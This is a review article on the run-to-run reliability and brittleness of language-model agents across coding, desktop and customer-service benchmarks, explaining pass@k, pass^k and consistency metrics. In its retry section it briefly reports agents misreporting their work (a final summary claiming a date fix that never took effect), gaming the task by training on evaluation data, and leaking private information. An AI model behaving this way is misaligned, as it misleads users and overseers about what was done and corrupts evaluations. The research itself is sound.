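# Reliability and brittleness of language-model agents across task variants, codebase sizes and difficulty levels

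## Benchmark scores and the meaning of reliability

A language-model agent is a language model together with software that lets it act in steps through tools. The model itself only produces text. The software, called a scaffold or harness, supplies prompts, tools and memory, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an automatic check for each, and usually publish one number per agent, the percentage of tasks it solved.

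Two agents can both score 60% on a benchmark and differ in reliability, which is how consistently an agent succeeds over repeated runs and over variants of a task. One agent might solve the same 60% of tasks on every run, while another might solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, or fail it when a user words the request differently. Brittleness is a large change in success caused by a change that should not matter, such as rewording the request.

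### One run, from bug report to verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a sample task based on a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. According to the error message, the code had used a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The agent receives this report (the "issue") and the codebase as it was before the fix, but not the tests used to evaluate its work.

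The next steps depend on the scaffold. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for such repairs. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads before its next step. For the SymPy bug, the agent might start by searching the code for `kernS`. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the scaffold returns only a suggestion to narrow the query. Opening a file shows at most 100 lines at a time. The model can then replace a range of lines, but a syntax checker discards any edit that would leave the file malformed, and the model has to try again. To keep the prompt short, the scaffold collapses all but the last five outputs to one line each. The run ends when the agent submits its change or exhausts its budget, which the paper sets at four dollars per task. If the budget runs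 out first, the scaffold submits whatever edits exist.

A grader then determines whether the attempt succeeded. A grader can be a set of tests, a script or a model, and here it is two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. In the SymPy example, the test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for the input in the bug report. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the repair and must still pass after it, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The attempt counts only if every test in both groups passes, so a nearly correct repair scores zero.

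A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "agent" to mean this combination, as does *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). The latter also describes a run as a sequence consisting of the opening prompt, the model's first response, the environment's reply, the model's second response, and so on. Each response depends on everything before it, so a different search term at step two can turn up a different file and may lead to a different repair.

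### The test sets that recur

The SymPy task comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, after software developers screened the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Bjarnason and colleagues call SWE-bench Verified the most widely used benchmark for coding agents, although OpenAI retired it as a frontier test in February 2026, explaining the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

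SWE-bench Pro uses the same format with larger tasks. It contains 1,865 problems from 41 projects, some of which are startups' private codebases (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The reference solutions change about 107 lines across four files on average. OpenAI recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

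*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle, and the agent must follow the company's written policy and use tools to change its database. The grader compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task requires. Later versions corrected the original tasks and added telecom, banking and voice, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

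GAIA (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) uses 466 questions, each with one short answer, to test general assistance. One easy question is how many people were enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on a US government website (the answer is 90). The three difficulty levels are roughly based on how many steps and tools the people who wrote the questions needed to answer them. A response is marked correct only if it matches the reference answer almost exactly.

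*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 369 tasks to carry out on a real desktop by mouse and keyboard, in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A script for each task checks the state of the machine at the end. Some tasks are impossible, and the correct response to those is to declare failure.

### Four sources of variation

When two results differ, the difference can come from the run, the variant, the task or the measuring instrument.

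An agent's result on a task can change from run to run because a model normally picks each piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely continuation, rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change the choice when the top candidates are close, as Bjarnason and colleagues explain. Tools add some randomness through timing. Within-task variance is the spread of outcomes when one agent repeats one task.

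A task variant changes a task's wording, setting, names or code but still requires the same skill. A seed task and its variants make up a task family. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Reordering the fields that a tool returns also creates a variant, as does a semantics-preserving transformation, which rewrites code without changing its behaviour. A brittle agent may solve the seed task but fail on some of its variants.

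Between-task variance is the spread of an agent's true success rates across tasks, which differ in difficulty. A wide spread is not a defect in the agent, since nobody expects a one-line repair and a change across four files to succeed equally often.

A benchmark score depends on the test setup as well as the agent. The setup includes the grader, the machine the agent runs on, and the limits on its time and money. A grader can reject a correct repair, and a time limit can stop an agent before it finishes one. Anthropic has argued that agents with different computing resources and time limits are not taking the same test. Graders can also be too lenient. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass even if it processed a return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires. The scaffold is part of the agent, so changing it produces a different agent, but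 anyone who compares several models through one scaffold is using it as part of the test setup.

The simulated customer in τ-bench improvises its messages from a fixed instruction, so the wording of the conversation varies slightly between runs of the same task. Repeated runs therefore measure the combined effect of randomness in the agent and its response to these variations.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

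Three measures describe repeated attempts. All of them are averages over the tasks in a benchmark.

- pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, with n at least as large as k. The estimates for that task are

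$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass^k is the share of these choices that contain only successes, and the estimate of pass@k is one minus the share that contain only failures. With five runs, three successes and k = 2, there are ten pairs of runs. Three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. One pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9.

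The counting formulas are unbiased, meaning that they give the true value on average over many experiments, because any k of the n independent runs are a fair sample of k runs. Plugging the observed rate of 0.6 into the laws of probability instead gives 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2 and 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2. On average, this shortcut gives estimates that are too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed the bias for pass@k.

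The two measures come from different settings, which still guide their use. Chen and colleagues credit Kulal and colleagues (2019) with pass@k, which suits code generation because a programmer can produce many candidates and keep one that passes the tests. It assumes that something can recognise a good attempt, but a customer-service agent has no such filter because every attempt reaches a customer. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to agent testing with that setting in mind, as part of τ-bench in 2024. Most published scores use neither measure. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, researchers typically run each task once and report the share solved as pass@1, so for each task n = 1 and c is either 0 or 1.

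### Two agents with the same score

Agent A always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each of the ten with probability 0.6, independently at every attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 60%. Their true values for larger k are:

| k | A, pass^k | A, pass@k | B, pass^k | B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 8% | 99% |
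| 10 | 60% | 60% | 0.6% | 99.99% |

Suppose agent A always solves the same six of ten benchmark tasks and always fails the other four, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. A single run may not be enough to distinguish them, because A always scores six and B scores exactly six about one time in four. Which agent is better depends on whether the user can reliably check the output. If so, B is far more useful, because a few retries solve nearly everything. Otherwise, A is easier to work with, since the user can learn which four tasks not to give it.

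Among agents with a pass@1 of 60%, A has the highest possible pass^5 and B the lowest. A common way to calculate pass^k is to raise the benchmark score to the power k. Anthropic's guide, for example, describes an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. It adds that by ten attempts pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. This is right for an agent like B. For A, neither pass@k nor pass^k changes as k increases, and for any agent in between, the calculation underestimates pass^k. An accurate calculation requires the success rates of individual tasks, which can't be determined from a single run.

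Some researchers reduce the comparison to one number. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses the ratio of pass^k to pass@1, which at k = 5 is 1 for A and about 0.13 for B. Rabanser and colleagues take each task's success rate p, compute (2p − 1)² and average over tasks, which gives 1 for A and 0.04 for B. An agent that fails every task every time would also score 1 on their measure. They intend this, because they want to measure consistency separately from capability. Their definition of reliability also includes whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail and how much harm its failures do. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to ordinary usage by defining reliability as the probability that all runs of a task succeed.

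### Which studies bear on which source

Repeating an identical task, however often, does not measure brittleness. Each source of variation needs its own kind of study. Agent A might fail three of the six tasks it now solves if someone reworded them, and its pass^5 on the original wording would still be 60%.

To measure how much an agent's results vary between runs, researchers repeat the same tasks with everything else held fixed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated OSWorld tasks and sorted them by whether an agent solved them on every run, some runs or none.

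Testing reliability across task variants requires a controlled experiment that changes the wording, a tool's interface or the names in the code, keeps the required skill the same, and compares success before and after the change. Because outcomes also differ from run to run, both versions of the task need to be run more than once.

Evidence about the task comes from comparisons across codebases and from difficulty curves, which plot success against a measure of difficulty. One such measure is the time a skilled person would need to complete the task. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate. Records of real software projects also provide evidence about the task, but with much less control. Work in these projects isn't assigned at random, so difficulty, codebase, user and agent tend to change together.

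Engineers check the benchmark itself by auditing its tests and task descriptions by hand, and researchers check it by running the same model on the same tasks with a different scaffold, grader or time limit.

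## Repeated runs of the same task

The most direct way to measure reliability is to run the same agent on the same task several times. Bjarnason and colleagues published an experiment with 60,000 such runs in February 2026. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One scaffold, nano-agent, was a minimal program they wrote themselves. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE's developers had used it to train their model.

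### Steady scores, unsteady tasks

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE with nano-agent, for example, scored 28.8% on its worst run and 32.4% on its best. The standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical run falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A team that ran its agent once before a change and once after it could easily see a two-point gain even if the agent had not improved.

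Results on individual tasks vary much more than these totals suggest, because good and bad luck on different tasks mostly cancel out. Imagine an agent with an even chance of solving each of 500 tasks. Nobody could predict any single result, yet the standard deviation of its score would be only √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points. Some of the measured values are not far below that. The measures for repeated attempts reveal what the totals hide:

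| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE solved more than half of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but fewer than one in six on all five. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 63.8% of tasks per attempt with the nano-agent scaffold and 35.4% with the R2E-Gym scaffold. Allowing five attempts with R2E-Gym added 24.9 points, the largest such gain in the study, which made up most of the difference from nano-agent's single-attempt rate.

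In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, variation on individual tasks also partly cancels out in the total. Over three rounds, the standard deviation of an agent's total was between 0.6 and 3.9 points, while its reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. The ranking of the eight agents changed little because their average scores ranged from 12% to 36%, and noise of a few points matters mainly when scores are close.

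### Why temperature 0 does not remove variation

Bjarnason and colleagues did half of their runs at temperature 0, but the standard deviation of the scores was no smaller for any of the six agents. At that setting, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%.

The variation between runs begins with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) by adding up thousands of products, and the hardware splits this work among many processing units. The split, and therefore the order of the additions, can depend on how many other requests the server is handling in the same batch, which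 changes from moment to moment.

Such tiny differences usually have no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can decide which one ranks first. A long run contains thousands of tokens, so near ties have many chances to occur. After the first different token, the model is reading different text, so the probabilities of all later tokens change. Tools can also make runs diverge without any rounding differences, because the model receives different text if a web page loads a moment late or a command times out.

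Repeated runs of the same task can diverge even at temperature 0, though later than at temperature 1.0. In pairs of runs by DeepSWE with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 56 at temperature 0 and 5 at temperature 1.0.

One pair of runs shows how a small difference can grow. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, was asked to make `Paginator`, a component of the Python web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, work with Python's standard loops. It wrote the same 93 tokens in both runs, then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. The first run's opening command searched one file, while the second run's searched a whole directory. Both runs found the right file, but the first inserted the new method where it broke the program's syntax, and the second inserted it in the right place.

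This example makes the mechanism plausible but does not prove that the choice of words caused the failure. To test that, researchers would have to restart many runs from token 94 with each wording. Many early differences are harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 short office tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. The final messages were almost never identical. Search terms and date formats also varied often, but neither kind of variation was associated with failure. Variation in the choice of tools was associated with failure. Agents succeeded 90.2% of the time where repeated runs used nearly the same tools in the same order, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Part of that difference may come from harder tasks, which could make an agent both less consistent and less successful.

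If differences grow over the course of a run, short tasks should vary less, and one study supports this. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature 0. Each task only required the model to write the correct tool call or calls, with no further steps. Across three models, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks were right in some runs and wrong in others.

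Removing randomness can also lower an agent's score. An agent that behaves identically on every run repeats its failures as well as its successes. With nano-agent, DeepSWE's average score fell from 31.4% at temperature 1.0 to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's hardly changed.

### How much of the unreliability is ambiguity

An agent's results might also vary between runs because its instructions are ambiguous. In April 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this explanation against others on OSWorld's desktop tasks. They first ran GPT-5 in the Agent S3 scaffold ten times on each task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% on all ten runs, so its results were mixed on roughly 42%.

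Reducing randomness, by setting the temperature to 0 and using server software whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, had mixed results. The share of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, two models trained for computer use, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. All three models still solved fewer tasks on all three runs than on an average run. Adding a fixed plan for each agent to follow returned Qwen3-VL-8B to about its original share and did little more for the other two.

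Cosmetic changes to the desktop also affected reliability. The researchers compared three runs on an unchanged desktop with three runs in which two used cosmetically altered desktops. The share of tasks solved on all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, a drop that could be due to chance, and did not change noticeably for Kimi K2.5.

To reduce ambiguity, they gave a language model the grader's code and had it rewrite each instruction to state what the grader would check, without giving away the solution. One original instruction asked the agent to use Google Scholar to add an entry for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to an existing table. The new version gave the location of the file, the six columns to fill, which citation figures to use and which link to copy. In two further conditions, the agent could retry up to five times after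 a failure. In one, it was told only that it had failed, and in the other, a simulated user also told it what was wrong. Each cell below gives pass@1 followed by pass^3, counting an attempt and its retries as one run.

| Model | Original | Clarified | Retries, told only of failure | Retries, told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6 / 45.4% | 68.1 / 57.6% | 64.5 / 55.7% | 73.0 / 63.2% |
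| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 / 61.2% | 73.1 / 67.3% | 73.2 / 66.8% | 77.4 / 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 / 35.7% | 55.5 / 38.2% | 62.3 / 49.6% | 72.7 / 63.4% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much ambiguity contributes. GPT-5 failed at least one of three runs on 54.6% of the tasks with the original instructions and 42.4% with the clarified ones, so clarification reduced the share of such tasks by about 22%. The same calculation gives 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% for Kimi K2.5. The estimate could be too low, because some misunderstandings only come to light during a run, or too high, because the rewritten instructions reflected the grader's code, which ordinary users never see. For example, a user who did not care which link the agent copied would not have called the original instruction ambiguous.

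GPT-5 did slightly better with one run and clear instructions than with retries and no explanation of the error, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with either. Kimi K2.5 gained much more from retries. All three did best when the simulated user explained the error, but that user also had information about what the grader expected.

Even with clear instructions, an agent can choose a good plan on one run and a poor one on the next. The researchers therefore compared successful and failed runs of each task, wrote a plan based on what had worked, and gave it to the agent for its next attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi K2.5's rose from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell at first, then recovered to slightly below its starting point. The researchers suspect that Claude often used code to make changes that the system comparing the runs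 could not see on the screen. The method also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded, information that is often missing in normal use.

### Passing once and passing every time

Tests on long professional tasks show a similar gap between passing once and passing every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work whose scripts grade each run as pass, partial or fail. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. The median task's score barely changed between runs, but 22 of the 87 tasks changed grade at least once.

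The researchers then repeated 50 of the 87 tasks with the same setup, and this time 23 changed grade, more than among all 87 in the first set. Five runs are a small sample and can easily miss instability. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row, which would make the task look perfectly stable. Chance may not explain the whole difference, since the model's provider could also have changed something between the two sets.

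*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, with up to five scaffolds each, on 100 everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. The tests ran between November 7 and December 2, 2026, with three attempts for every setting, or 84,600 attempts in all. On average, 42.9% of attempts passed. At least one attempt passed in 59.9% of the groups of three, and all three passed in 26.5%. That last figure lies between the roughly 8% expected if every group had the same 42.9% chance on each attempt and the 42.9% expected if every group always passed or always failed.

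The highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts. It passed at least once in 75.1% of the groups of three attempts, and all three times in 48.8%. Strict grading contributes to the failures, because an attempt must meet every requirement to pass. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but 518 attempts failed only because the answer did not name the required source files. A language model grades 90 of the 100 tasks, and its grade for the same answer can vary, so some of the apparent unreliability may come from the grader.

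These experiments all divide results into a few grades, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, used a continuous score to show how the quality of the work varies. They built six agents from three scaffolds and two models and ran each one 52 times on the same task. Each agent had to improve a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. They scored the resulting program on a million flights the agent never saw, using the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

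Every run that followed the task's rules improved on the original program's score of 0.7148, so by that standard the agents were completely reliable. But the improvement varied so much that about half of the runs would have missed a pass mark of 0.741. The typical standard deviation for one agent was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six agents' averages. In comparisons of two agents that used the same model, with three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Many users have only a single task, so they can't average out this luck across several tasks.

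### Are more capable agents more consistent?

More capable agents solve more tasks on every run, but that alone does not mean they are more consistent. The ratio of pass^k to pass@1 is higher for high-scoring agents even when all their results are random. With three runs, an agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a ratio of 0.81, while one with a 50% chance has a ratio of 0.25.

A fairer comparison measures where an agent's pass^3 falls between the lowest and highest values possible given its score p. The lowest is p³, when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and the highest is p, when it solves the same tasks every time. The formula (pass^3 − p³) / (p − p³) gives 0 at the lowest value and 1 at the highest. The table applies it to the original OSWorld runs by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.

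| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 / pass@1 | Position from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The simple ratio always rises with the score. The adjusted measure mostly does too, but the differences are smaller, and Qwen3-VL-8B has a higher value than the more capable Kimi K2.5. The two coding agents in the first table fit the general pattern. The same calculation for five runs gives 0.73 for Devstral-2 and 0.44 for DeepSWE.

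Newer models are not consistently more stable across repeated runs. Sediqin and colleagues also examined public results from Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks, with five runs per task. They counted the tasks each model passed on its first run, then checked whether it passed them again on the other four. Claude Opus 5 passed 34 tasks on its first run but failed 12 of them at least once in later runs. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43, of which 21 were unstable in the same way. The unstable share fell from 11 of 19 passes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 of 37 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 12 of 34 for Claude Opus 5 to 13 of 47 for Claude Opus 5.5. On Agents' Last Exam, however, Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5. The Terminal-Bench runs also came from separate submissions with their own scaffolds and settings, so the differences in stability may not be due to the models alone.

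In this evidence, more capable models tend to be more consistent, but there are enough exceptions that a user can't infer one from the other. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found only small improvements in reliability as models became more capable.

### What retries can repair

If an agent solves a task on some runs, trying again will often produce a success. Repeated attempts can also help a lot when every attempt delivers something usable. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the gain from making several attempts and keeping the best program that followed the rules, judged on data the agent was allowed to use. Three attempts raised the median score on the hidden flights by 0.0081, almost as much as the 0.0091 that agents gained on average from a larger model. Ten attempts raised it by 0.0136. They mainly protected against bad luck, improving the 5th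 percentile of results by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076 compared with a single attempt.

Retries help much less on tasks that the agent almost never completes. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office workflows in real business software, most of them more than 100 steps long. The best agents completed 3.8% of the tasks. For four models, keeping the best of three attempts raised the average partial score by about 8 points, but a higher partial score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent completed more tasks.

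Long tasks are hard to finish because errors accumulate. If a workflow has 12 checkpoints and the agent passes each independently with probability 0.95, it passes all 12 only 54% of the time. In practice, the checkpoints are not independent, since later steps build on earlier ones. One workflow required the agent to create a customer record for a company called Arcturus Digital. Claude Opus 4.6 also filled in a contact person's name, so the software created an individual customer instead. The agent then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong record. A later report showed the expected balance and the contact's name, with the company's name in brackets, and the agent took this as confirmation.

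Six of the nine models listed for this task failed to create the company record, and none completed the whole workflow. This suggests a shared misunderstanding of the software more than bad luck, although only repeated runs by the same model could confirm it. An agent that misreads a form the same way every time will not fix the problem by starting over, and needs either an explanation of the error or a better understanding of the software.

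A user who relies on the agent's own report may not know that a retry is needed. In another workflow, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it had dated a bill March 19 instead of March 20 and set out to correct it. It never checked whether the correction had worked, and its final summary gave the right date while the record still had the wrong one.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several runs can also select one that broke the rules, unless someone checks for violations first. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores.

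Some failures do damage before anyone can retry. Koc and colleagues graded safety as well as correctness, including whether an agent withheld private information when it answered an email. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% failed a safety requirement. A user who retried until the work was correct would accept those attempts, and retrying cannot undo an email that an earlier attempt has already sent.

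## Small changes to instructions, questions and tools

To test for brittleness, researchers have to change a task without changing the skill it requires, which is difficult. Suppose one user asks an agent to "book me a flight to New York on Friday morning" and another writes "I need to fly to New York, leaving Friday AM". Both want the same booking, so the wording should make no difference. If the user leaves out the day, the agent may fail because it lacks information. If the user switches from Friday to Saturday halfway through, the agent has all the information but a harder job. Published tests often mix these kinds of change, so a single "robustness" score can cover quite different weaknesses.

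A broken tool is a borderline case. When a flight search times out, the goal stays the same, but the agent also has to notice the error and try again.

### Paraphrases, broken tools and altered interfaces

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each model used one scaffold per benchmark and attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed that setting. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

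- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions, meant to keep the meaning.
- Tools failed at random, with a probability of 0.2. The faults included login errors and failed calls.
- Tools used different names and formats. A flight database might list the airline before the departure time, for example, or write "Jan 15, 2025" in place of "2025-01-15".

The score for each change is the agent's success rate under the new conditions divided by its original success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

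Most models scored close to 1 with failing tools and with altered interfaces. Paraphrased instructions hurt many of them more, though the damage varied widely between models and the newest ones did somewhat better. The researchers call this counterintuitive, since a technical failure seems more serious than a change in wording. One possible reason is that a failing tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can retry. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, three calls in a row all fail less than 1% of the time. A reworded instruction produces no error message, so an agent that misreads it carries on.

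These ratios can hide brittleness on individual tasks. An agent that gains ten tasks and loses ten others after a paraphrase scores a perfect 1, even though the paraphrase changed twenty results. The ratios can also suggest brittleness where there is none. An agent that attempts 26 tasks once under each of five paraphrases makes 130 attempts. At a success rate of 60%, the difference in success rate between two such sets of attempts can have a standard deviation of up to 6 points from chance alone. A paraphrase that accidentally dropped a detail would also lower success, even if the agent were not sensitive to wording.

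### The formula for outcome consistency

The researchers used the five runs on the original tasks to calculate outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives (2p − 1)². If an airline's agent approves the same valid refund request in three of five runs, it scores 0.04 on that task. The possible scores with five runs are:

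| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

One failure in five runs lowers a task's score by almost two thirds, but five runs still make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true score of 0, but would score 0.2 on average over five runs, because it would succeed or fail at least four times by luck more than a third of the time. In general, the expected score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true score. This shrinks the differences between agents but doesn't change their expected order.

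Rabanser and colleagues wanted a consistency measure that does not depend on accuracy, but theirs still partly does. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts cannot score below 0.64, however its failures are distributed, and neither can one that succeeds on only 10%, because it fails so regularly. At 50%, any score from 0 to 1 is possible. This matters for their surprising finding that small models often matched or beat large ones on consistency. They suspect that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a problem. But some small models may also score well because they fail most tasks every time, and a model's score can fall as it improves from poor to mediocre.

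The same arithmetic may explain why, for most models, consistency rose or fell steadily from the easiest of GAIA's three difficulty levels to the hardest. The researchers note that one might instead expect a U-shape, with the least consistent results on tasks of medium difficulty. A strong model that solves nearly all the easy tasks and half of the hard ones would become steadily less consistent as difficulty increased, while a weak model that solves half of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones would become steadily more consistent. Each model would show only one side of the U because GAIA's range of difficulty would be too narrow to reveal the other.

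Most models' costs also became less predictable as tasks got harder, and Gemini models and many Claude models took more actions on difficult tasks. Paraphrases, failing tools and altered interfaces did not systematically do more or less damage on harder tasks. This suggests that brittleness is not just a result of agents working near their limits, and that testing for it on easy tasks can still be informative.

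### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than the researchers' overall reliability score. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks have a more regular structure, which makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended questions allow many more kinds of mistake.

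The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency covers the outcome, the sequence of actions and the cost, while robustness covers the three altered conditions. Predictability measures how well the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent states its confidence, and the researchers square the difference between that figure and the result. An agent that reports 90% confidence loses 0.81 points if it failed and 0.01 if it succeeded. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

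Part of the flat trend comes from how the score is calculated. Results for failing tools and altered interfaces make up two ninths of the total and were already close to the maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. Other parts of the score moved in different directions. Newer models state confidence levels closer to their real success rates. They are also generally better at giving higher confidence to successes than to failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some recent models got worse.

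Outcome consistency, which is closest to reliability in the ordinary sense, stayed low for all the models. Agents tended to use the same kinds of tools from run to run but in a different order. The low outcome consistency agrees with the repeated-run experiments on coding and desktop tasks, in which capable agents also failed tasks they had solved before.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, cover a small part of what agents do. They also warn that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the most accurate setting. Bjarnason and colleagues found no such gain in reliability from temperature 0 on coding tasks, so the warning may not apply everywhere. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, a language model judged the safety violations, and its judgements contain errors. An early preprint of the study also contained a mistake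 in the calculation of outcome consistency, which other researchers spotted.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can correctly report complete confidence every time. Someone might therefore argue that researchers should focus on capability and let reliability follow.

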